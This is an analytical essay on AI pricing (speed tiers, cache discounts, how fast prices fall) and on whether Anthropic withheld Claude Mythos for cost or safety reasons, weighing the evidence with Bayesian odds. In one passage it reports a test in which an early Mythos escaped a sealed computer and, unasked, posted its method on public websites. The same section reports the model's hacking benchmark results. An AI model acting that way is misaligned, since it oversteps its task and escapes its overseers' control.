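AI companies can charge very different prices for the same model, depending on how fast they run it. Besides the fast modes described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic sell priority service, for which OpenAI charges 2.5 times the standard price on GPT-5.5. Kan and colleagues explain that companies promise only vaguely that a fast mode will be faster, while for priority service they guarantee a minimum speed, such as more than 50 tokens a second for over 99% of the time. Some fast products are separate models. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a distilled version of GPT-5.3 that runs on another company's chips, so its price is a poor guide to what it would cost to speed up GPT-5.3 itself.

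Speed costs more partly because the operator has to use smaller batches. But impatient customers will also pay more than the extra cost. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model both effects with these two formulas:

```
value to the customer  =  x^α × y^β × (longest tolerable wait − actual wait)^γ

cost to the seller     =  hardware cost per second × seconds per batch / tasks in the batch
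```

Here x and y are the numbers of input and output tokens, and α and β describe how much additional tokens help. The exponent γ is higher for customers who care more about time. The seller can't see anyone's γ, but it can offer a slow service on cheap hardware and a fast one on better hardware and let customers choose.

Suppose a patient customer values a task at $3 if it runs slowly and $4 if it runs fast, while a customer in a hurry values it at $2 and $10. If the seller charges $3 for slow service and $9 for fast, the patient customer buys the slow service and the hurried one buys the fast, and the seller doesn't need to know which is which. If the slow service costs $2 to run and the fast one $4, the fast price is three times as high but the fast cost is only twice as high. Estimating the cost of speed from the two prices would therefore overstate it.

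McDougall and Sankaralingam used measured response times for clusters of eight H100s and eight B200s, with batches of up to 64 requests and inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. In 83% of the 105 combinations of assumptions they tested, urgent and patient customers chose different services, as the theory predicts. When the hardware cost of a task was a large share of its value to the customer, selling two speeds earned 26 to 66% more profit than the best single service. When customers valued each task very highly and the better chips cost only a little more, the seller did just as well by offering everyone the fast service.

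The model assumes a single seller. Competitors with equally good AI models would push the price of speed closer to its cost, so the profit figures probably overstate what Anthropic or OpenAI could gain. The model could also explain why AI companies charge a flat price per token. The cost of a task at a given speed doesn't depend on how many tasks the customer brings, so the seller has no cost-based reason to offer volume discounts.

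### Paying for stored text

An AI agent working on a long job sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, so its bill depends heavily on the cache-read price, the discounted rate for stored text. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a cache-read price of 25 cents per million tokens, down from $1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* noted that the base price stayed at $10 and $50.

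Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that the 75% cut in the price of stored tokens saved about $1.40 per task, which implies that each task used nearly 1.9 million of them. But Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so the cost of a task still rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. Without the cut, it would have been about $5.16.

If 25 cents covers Anthropic's cost of reusing stored text, the old price was at least four times that cost. OpenAI made similar cuts at about the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its discount on stored text from 90% to 95% with GPT-6.1 Sol. In November, OpenAI charged 40 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $1 for GPT-6 Astra. Competition or cheaper storage could explain the cuts.

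The cut affects estimates of Anthropic's income that are based on its list prices. Nesov assumes a mix of tokens in which about 88% are stored text. With that mix, a million tokens would have brought in an average of $2.86 before the cut and $2.20 after it, a fall of 23%, even though the two most quoted prices stayed the same.

### How fast prices fall

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by David Roodman and Lynette Bye, measures the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score as newer models come out. It finds that this cost falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months.

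An earlier Epoch AI estimate used token prices instead. The group measured how quickly the price per million tokens fell for models that reached a given score, using six benchmarks and the leading models of the previous three years. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. This method overstates the saving if the newer, cheaper models generate more tokens to reach the same score, as reasoning models usually do.

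Du holds the price bracket fixed instead of the ability. For this part of the paper, Du collected 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three brackets by input price. Du then fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each bracket:

```
price after t years  =  starting price × e^(−λt)        half-life  =  ln 2 / λ
```

The table puts the results on the same scale as Epoch AI's.

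| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier | Benchmark score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Du, economy models | Price bracket, under $0.50 | 1.9-fold (half-life 1.10 years) |
| Du, mid-priced models | Price bracket, $0.50 to $5 | 1.6-fold (half-life 1.55 years) |
| Du, flagship models | Price bracket, over $5 | 1.2-fold (half-life 3.59 years) |

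For flagship models, time explains only 3% of the variation in price, so Du concludes that their prices don't decline steadily. But the price brackets partly produce this result. A model priced below $5 doesn't count as a flagship, however good it is, so flagship prices can't fall below $5. Du also applies the brackets inconsistently. The mid-priced bracket stops at $5, but the paper's main example of a mid-priced decline starts with GPT-4 at $30.

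Du also finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million input tokens. Du attributes the change to competition. The timing fits that explanation, but the statistical test is weaker than it looks because Du tried every possible date and reported the one with the strongest result.

All of these estimates track prices, so a company that accepts a lower margin looks the same as one that has found a cheaper way to run its models. Developers can also train a small model to do well on a particular benchmark without making it equally good at other work, so the price of a given score can fall faster than the price of the ability it is supposed to measure. Kan and colleagues report that Google had a budget of at least $100 million in 2025 just for practice questions in the style of one exam. Private questions make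 it harder to train for a specific test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers.

### Why the newest model need not get cheaper

Even when the price of a fixed ability falls steeply, the best available model may not get cheaper, because companies often use the savings to run a larger model or to let a model reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

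Several releases in 2026 fit that pattern. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported that running the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 on Fable 5 and $4,970 on Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens. A newer model can also be cheaper than the one before it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra at a 20% lower token price.

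If a task costs $100 on a new model and prices fall 13-fold a year, then a year later some model will do it for less than $8. OpenAI took less than three months to offer GPT-6 Astra's score at 15% of the cost. Serving cost might explain why a company keeps a large model off the market indefinitely, as a smaller one catches up with it. But it can't easily explain why a company would keep an ability from customers for several years, unless the company has stopped making its models cheaper to run.

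## How to tell a cost reason from a safety reason

Prices and cost estimates can show that a company might have saved money by holding a model back, but not that it did so for that reason. That depends on whether it would have held the model back if the model were dangerous but as cheap to serve as its predecessor, and whether it would have done so if the model were harmless but expensive. The answers to these two questions give four cases.

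| Case | Release if cheap but dangerous? | Release if harmless but expensive? | What would end the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | Yes | No | Enough chips |
| Safety alone | No | Yes | Good enough safeguards |
| Either sufficient | No | No | Chips and safeguards together |
| Both needed | Yes | Yes | Chips or safeguards, whichever come first |

The least obvious case is "both needed", where neither cost nor risk alone would have stopped the release. In an invented example, a company expects to earn $50 million from a model on the chips it has, but expects misuse to cost it $100 million in lawsuits and lost trust, so it holds the model back. It would release the model if serving it were cheap enough to raise earnings to $200 million, or if the model were harmless. This can happen at any company that weighs risk against revenue instead of refusing some risks regardless of revenue.

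In practice, nobody can cleanly separate a real model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software does so largely because it is good at programming, so a version without that programming skill might also attract fewer customers.

When a company truthfully says that danger was a reason for holding back a model, it rules out only the possibility that cost was the sole reason. Danger may have been the sole reason, either reason may have been enough by itself, or the company may have held the model back only because both applied. In the last case, the company will release the model when its new chips arrive, even without better safeguards. In the other two, new chips alone won't lead to a release.

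A statement about what the company would otherwise have done is more useful. According to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a filmed interview, Amodei said that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially, but that the company delayed it because of cyber risks. If that is right, Anthropic would have released Mythos had it been harmless, which leaves only "safety alone" and "both needed" as possible explanations.

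Even when a company denies that compute is a constraint, a lack of compute may still prevent a wider release. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that in spring 2026 the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing both computing capacity and security. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic could have enough compute for 70 more companies but not for a release to everyone.

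### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't run the two thought experiments, but they can look at how a company behaves during a hold and when it ends.

| What to look at | Expected if cost or chips are the reason | Expected if danger is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the hold | New chips, cheaper serving or weaker demand for other models | New safeguards, or repairs to whatever the model could attack |
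| How the company limits access | By volume, with quotas and waiting lists | By who the user is and what they ask about |
| Whether anyone can buy at a high price | Yes | No |
| How much the company uses the model itself | A lot if research is the best use of the chips, little if the model isn't worth running | A lot if only outsiders' misuse is the worry, little if the model itself misbehaves |
| What a rival with a similar model and more chips does | Releases it | Holds it back too |

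A release date is most informative about why a company held a model back when chips and safeguards arrive months apart, but often they arrive closer together. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said the company was releasing Claude Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But Anthropic introduced the guardrails and a new price on the same day. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that companies had just begun to limit their spending on tokens. Weaker demand is one thing that would end a hold imposed for economic reasons.

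How Anthropic limited access at that launch is better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Both had the same price. Only vetted partners could get Mythos 5. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but it passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Serving cost can't explain different rules for the same model at the same price. Passing requests to the smaller model couldn't have saved many chips either, since at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Nolan. The rules show that Anthropic cared who used the model and for what, but they don't explain why it had sold no version to the public two months earlier.

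When every approved customer is a large company, it is harder to tell whether the developer limited access for safety or because of cost. Large companies may be the most trustworthy users, but they also pay the most. A safety reason is more likely if the developer turns away rich customers or admits poor ones, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

A high price solves a cost problem because customers who value the model less drop out, but it doesn't solve a safety problem, because a criminal group or a hostile government can still pay. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to any developer willing to pay 30 times GPT-4o's input price. Companies that restrict a model because of its cost usually charge a high price like this before they give up on the model altogether. If a company refuses to sell at any price, cost is a less likely reason, but the company may still fear copying, since a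 rival that wants to distil the model would also pay a lot.

Heavy use inside the company is the most ambiguous sign. It suggests that the model isn't too expensive to run for some purposes and that its makers aren't very afraid of what it might do there. It doesn't show whether they are keeping it from customers out of caution or because they want the chips for themselves. Companies favour their own uses even when no danger is involved. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, explaining that new chips go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research, and that customers of its cloud business, Azure, get the remainder. Hood said that Azure's growth would have been over 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

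A rival's behaviour helps distinguish a cost reason from a safety reason only if the rival has a comparable model and enough chips to sell it. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra that August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework. A company with more chips was also holding back, which makes a shortage a less likely explanation for holds in general. But if a rival did release its model, the danger could still be real, because the rival might be less careful.

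### Combining the signs

An observer can combine several weak signs using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the first hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

```
new odds  =  old odds  ×  ratio for sign 1  ×  ratio for sign 2  ×  ...
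```

The two hypotheses here concern what the company would do if it had plenty of chips. The first is that it would still hold the model back, which covers "safety alone" and "either sufficient". The second is that it would release the model, which covers "cost alone" and "both needed". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Sign | Probability if the company would keep holding | Probability if it would release | Ratio |
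|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses users by vetting them | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Nobody else can buy at any price | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A rival with more chips also holds back | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Staff use the model heavily | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

An observer who starts with even odds and sees all four signs multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.75 to get odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the company would keep holding the model back.

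That answer is too high, because the formula works only if the signs are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, and the signs in the top two rows are not. A company that refuses to sell to anyone outside an approved list must have an approved list, so the vetting adds no information once the refusal is known. The two signs therefore have a combined ratio of 3 instead of 6, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%.

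The rival's hold may not be independent evidence either. Suppose the observer learns that a government had asked both companies to wait, and that the rival would have complied whatever the first company's reasons were. The third ratio is then 1 instead of 2, and the odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4, perhaps because the company had a known chip shortage, would end at 36%.

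Real signs tend to be correlated, because one decision can produce several of them. A company's decision to run a partner programme for security work can lead to the vetting, the refusal to sell and the public explanation. An observer who counts these separately is counting the same decision three times. A sign with a different origin is stronger evidence than another detail of the programme. For example, the company might receive a delivery of chips and not use them to widen access.

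### Why a cheap hold predicts little

Governments and customers mostly want to know what a company will do next. Political scientists who study how rivals judge each other's intentions give more weight to costly signals than to cheap ones. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. It described four kinds:

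- Tying hands means making a public commitment, so that breaking it damages the sender's reputation.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as investments in facilities for testing models.
- Installment costs fall in the future, such as the cost of letting others keep checking a system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them later, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

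Holding a model back for a long time can work like an installment cost, since the company gives up revenue every month. But it loses revenue only if selling the model would have earned more than the best other use of the chips. The invented company with 1,000 chips made more money by holding its large model back while chips were short. A careful company and a reckless one would both have done this, so the delay is almost no evidence of which kind of company it is.

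Once that company has 300 spare chips and no better use for them, it gives up $27 million a month by not selling the large model. A reckless company would now release it, so if this company still holds it back, outsiders have some evidence of caution. They had no such evidence when chips were scarce, because a reckless company would have held the model back too.

The title of the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* implies that the company breaks promises when keeping them is too expensive. Anthropic's best answer is Amodei's account, reported by NDTV, of an earlier decision. He says the company had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid starting a race in which other companies would skip safety checks. Claude came out in March 2023, and Amodei said the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according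 to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is a much bigger sacrifice than keeping a model off the market during a shortage of computing capacity. Still, Amodei was describing the decision more than three years later, and a young company might have struggled to serve an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off access from China, at a time when that was a significant share of its revenue. The net loss would be smaller if the company was short of chips, because it could have sold the freed capacity to other customers.

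A public commitment is a strong signal only as long as breaking it would hurt the company. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, and most news coverage described the change as a retreat from a promise not to build dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this description was oversimplified but not wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reported that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute went further and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If many people already believe this, Anthropic has less reputation to lose by backing down again, so its next promise is a weaker signal.

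### Whether the motive matters

Holding back a model can prevent harm whatever the reason. If a company keeps a model with strong hacking skills from the public for three months because it has too few chips, defenders still get three months to repair their software. How much that helps is uncertain. The security expert Alex Stamos described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If models are only a step beyond human ability, there may be a huge but finite number of flaws to find and fix. Otherwise, each new model may find kinds of flaws nobody had imagined.

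A hold can still be useful if it cost the company little, but defenders need to know how long they have. A company that is holding a model back because it is dangerous may extend the hold if repairs take longer than expected, whereas a hold caused by a shortage of chips will end when the chips are installed, whether or not the repairs are finished.

The same decision can also serve both safety and profit, and then it may be pointless to ask which one the company "really" cared about. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has developed this view of Anthropic most fully. In his April 2026 article on Mythos, he supported using the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them, then gave commercial reasons for restricting access to it. Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models, and opening Mythos to subscribers on flat-rate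 plans would make the shortage much worse. Keeping the model away from companies that might distil it would also protect Anthropic's prices. It could even help Anthropic get chips on better terms, because companies running open models need the same scarce chips and would have less use for them if nobody could copy Claude's abilities into those models.

Two months later, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson said he sympathised with cynics who saw Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but he thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments. He calls the fact that each resulting policy is also good for business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". One of his examples is Anthropic's decision to keep all data from the use of Fable 5 for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data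 to stop people getting round its safeguards and wouldn't train on it. Thompson expects it eventually will, because the data is so valuable.

He compares Anthropic with Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were". "I respect this alignment, and I fear it," he wrote. He fears that people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything, and that this matters more with superintelligence than with a phone.

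If Thompson is right, testing Anthropic's sincerity won't reveal what it would do if safety and profit conflicted. Its leaders may not know themselves, because they have seldom had to choose. Amodei's account supports part of this. He said in the June interview that Anthropic had deliberately picked a business model that "largely aligns with our values", and so faced far fewer hard choices. Safety and profit therefore coincide partly because Anthropic planned it that way, which is to its credit, but outsiders have fewer decisions from which to learn its priorities.

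Amodei also said in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, according to Fortune (2026). But Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the company's safety focus helps it win large business customers. Both can be true, since a reputation for caution may be profitable over several years even if a particular delay loses money. The decisions worth studying are those in which caution was expensive and brought no obvious return.

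A company's motives would matter less if the law forbade it to release a dangerous model without certain safeguards and a regulator could check them. Experience with voluntary promises supports the case for binding rules. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The study recommends that future commitments have clear definitions and ways for the public to verify them.

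But lawmakers deciding whether to pass such a rule still have to predict what companies would do without it, so they need to know why companies are holding models back now. If the main reason is a shortage of chips, a rule may look unnecessary while the shortage lasts, because companies aren't releasing the models it would cover. Lawmakers who wait for a dangerous release before acting may then have to write the rule while several companies are releasing such models at once.

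## Claude Mythos: too dangerous, too expensive, or both?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and offered it only to selected organisations, citing its skill at breaking into computers. In a draft of the announcement that had leaked twelve days earlier, Anthropic also called the model very expensive to run. The company had therefore put both possible reasons for the restriction, danger and cost, in writing before the restricted release began. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public, with new safeguards and a much lower price.

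| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports on the leaked draft |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 1 May | Newspapers report that the White House opposes wider access |
| 2 June | Anthropic gives access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users |

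### Internal use from February

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours checking an early version for harmful behaviour before letting staff use it widely. This was the first time it had done so, as a precaution in case the model damaged the company's systems. Staff got access on 24 February.

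They came to use it broadly, often with less supervision than they had given earlier models. Anthropic considered Preview its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk of harm through its own actions, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In one test, Anthropic told an early version to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Since Anthropic accepted this kind of risk inside the company, the risk is unlikely to have been the main reason for keeping the model from customers.

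Anthropic might also have wanted the chips for its own research. It used Preview extensively in its daily work, but judged it not close to replacing its research scientists, especially the senior ones. In the first weeks, staff credited Preview with several major research contributions, which Anthropic investigated and found to be real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. It estimated that the model would have to raise productivity about ten times as much as it did to double the company's overall rate of progress. Research is therefore a weaker explanation for this hold than it would be for a model that could do a researcher's job.

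### The leaked draft

The public learned of Claude Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that a draft blog post about the model was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left where anyone could search for them. Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public by default. The company confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers and described the files as early drafts.

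In the draft, Anthropic warned that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and that similar models would soon exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give access first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software.

In the draft, Anthropic also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and warned that customers would find it very expensive too, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release" and would gradually widen access through its API in the meantime.

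Under this plan, Anthropic would decide who got the model first based on the danger it posed, and would have to bring down its cost before everyone could have it. Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it isn't a candid internal memo, but it shows that the company treated cost as an obstacle before outsiders began to argue about its motives. Cost doesn't explain why defenders came first, though, because a company worried only about cost would have started with the customers who would pay the most.

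In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against making Claude Mythos generally available "largely" because of the model's cyber abilities, which allows for other reasons.

### What Mythos Preview could do

The test results supported the warning. Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic took from Cybench, a standard test, in each of ten attempts. In CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best Claude model. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Preview did it reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

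Outside testers also found limits. Preview failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. It was, however, the first model to complete the testers' simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but the tests did not show it could defeat good defences.

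Mythos's ability to find unknown flaws was a more immediate problem. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei gave figures at an event on 5 May. An earlier Claude model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox, while Mythos had found almost 300, plus probably tens of thousands in other software. Anthropic had not announced many of these because only a small fraction had been fixed. Anyone else with the model could have searched for the same flaws, so Anthropic had a reason to restrict access that was unrelated to chips.

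### Who could use it

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and access also went to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so participants could do a lot of work without paying. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

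Participants had to pass vetting and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them with classifiers but didn't block their requests, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. For future models on general release, it planned to block clearly malicious requests and most of the riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence.

These rules fit a safety explanation better than a cost explanation. A bank couldn't buy Preview for financial analysis at any price, while a maintainer of free software could get it with credits. The choice of partners is weaker evidence for the safety explanation than the limit on what they could do, because most launch partners were rich technology companies that Anthropic would want as customers anyway.

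The partner list also weakens the idea that Anthropic held Preview back for fear of copying. Google and Microsoft train their own models, and Anthropic let both use Preview, which would have been a strange choice if it mainly wanted to keep the model away from competitors. It may still have trusted them to keep to the terms while worrying about other companies, including the Chinese ones it had accused in February of copying Claude.

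Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive for withholding Mythos. Lichtenberg writes that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an emergency meeting about the model's risks. Anthropic was announcing products for the financial industry, which it regards as a key customer, and the attention probably helped sales of its other models. But Anthropic could have published the same warnings and sold Preview with some restrictions, so publicity alone doesn't explain nine weeks without a public release.

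### How much computing the limited release needed

Project Glasswing probably used only a small part of Anthropic's computing. If Preview's users had the mix of tokens that Nesov assumes for Claude (2% output, with 90% of the input stored text), an average million tokens cost them:

```
0.02 × $125  +  0.98 × (0.1 × $25  +  0.9 × $2.50)  =  $7.16
```

At that rate, $100 million in credits buys about 14 trillion tokens. OpenAI's API was processing more than that every day in March 2026. Based on Nesov's estimate of what Mythos 5 costs to run, Anthropic would spend less than $5 million producing those tokens. If Preview cost three times as much to run, the cost would be about $14 million. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Participants could also pay for use beyond the credits, which would raise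 the total, but Anthropic could afford to serve them.

Serving Preview to everyone would have taken far more chips. Whether that would have been a bad use of them depends on how much Anthropic could have earned by running other models on them. The table compares Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, using Nesov's estimates of running costs and his mix of tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Preview cost to run, so the last two rows show two possible costs.

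| Model | Revenue per million tokens | Computing cost per million tokens | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.43 | $0.24 | about $6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $2.86 | $0.33 | about $9 |
| Mythos Preview, if it cost the same to run as Mythos 5 | $7.16 | $0.33 | about $22 |
| Mythos Preview, if it cost three times as much | $7.16 | $0.98 | about $7 |

In both rows for Preview, Anthropic would have earned more by selling Preview than by selling Opus from the same computing. A shortage of chips would have been a reason to sell as much of the expensive model as customers would buy. Preview would lose this advantage only if it cost more than about 3.6 times as much to run as Mythos 5.

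That is possible, since by Nesov's estimate each token cost at least twice as much until Anthropic's new Google chips arrived. "Very expensive for us to serve" could mean two or ten times as much. Anthropic also needed enough customers at $125 per million output tokens to keep the batches full. OpenAI had given up on GPT-4.5 at a similar output price, but GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than its cheaper rivals, whereas Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6.

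So the high cost of each token doesn't by itself show that selling Preview would have been a mistake. Anthropic could have offered a limited supply, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5, charged $25 and $125, and raised the price if demand exceeded that supply.

### The argument over capacity

There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring. Amodei said in a June interview that the company had planned for its computing capacity to grow tenfold in a year, but that its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic had recently added usage limits that frustrated many customers. OpenAI told investors in April that it was adding capacity faster than Anthropic, which also suggests a shortage, but OpenAI was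 a rival with an obvious interest in making that claim.

Capacity was also one of the White House's reasons for opposing access for about 70 more companies. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report, officials feared that Anthropic couldn't serve the extra companies without hindering the government's use of the model.

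The government was a customer protecting its own service, so its concern isn't independent evidence of how many chips Anthropic had, but it was probably more than a guess. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that the National Security Agency was among the users, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company had made new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

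Anthropic told Axios that it was discussing with the government how to bring in more users. Its denial that compute was a constraint is believable for the 70 additional companies, because if about 50 organisations needed little compute, 70 more shouldn't have needed much either.

The officials could still have been right if only a few of Anthropic's racks had enough linked memory to run Preview well. In that case, 70 heavy users might slow the service for everyone even while using a small share of the company's total computing. Without figures on Anthropic's racks, outsiders can't tell whether this was happening.

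Whatever the truth about capacity, Anthropic was asking for permission to widen access, so neither its own caution nor its supply of chips ruled out more vetted users. On 2 June it went further than the plan officials had opposed. It added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

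Computing capacity was probably growing by then. The rental contract for Colossus 1, which covers more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, runs until May 2029. It is worth more than $40 billion, or a little under three years of payments at the reported monthly rate, which suggests that it began around the middle of 2026. Even if these chips ran Mythos badly, they could take over work on smaller models and free more suitable machines for Mythos.

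### What the delay cost, and what rivals released

Amodei put the case for a safety motive most directly in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's conduct. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) describes his reply, which listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One concerned Mythos. Amodei said Anthropic had models of this class in February but waited until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, to release one generally. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

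The headline on Constantin's article puts the delay at four months, but part of that was the internal testing companies normally do before selling a new model. Preview's system card was ready only on 7 April. If Anthropic would otherwise have released the model that day, safety concerns delayed it by about nine weeks. That is still a large part of the lead Amodei described on 5 May, when he guessed that other leading American companies were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese companies perhaps six to twelve.

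Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos in a British government test of models' ability to carry out a complete cyberattack.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that danger wasn't the only thing delaying Anthropic, but OpenAI may have trusted its safeguards more or accepted more risk. The two models' nearly equal results in one kind of attack also don't show that GPT-5.5 could find unknown flaws as well as Mythos did. Still, at least one company with enough chips thought it could release a model with dangerous cyber skills that spring.

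In October, about six months after Glasswing launched, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Amodei had guessed that Chinese developers would take about that long to catch up. The restricted release therefore gave defenders a head start over anyone relying on Chinese models, but a smaller one over anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

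### What changed on 9 June

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it met both of its earlier conditions for a general release at the same time. In the leaked draft, it had promised greater efficiency first, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Preview. In April, it had said that a general release would depend on strong enough safeguards, and it now had a new set of classifiers.

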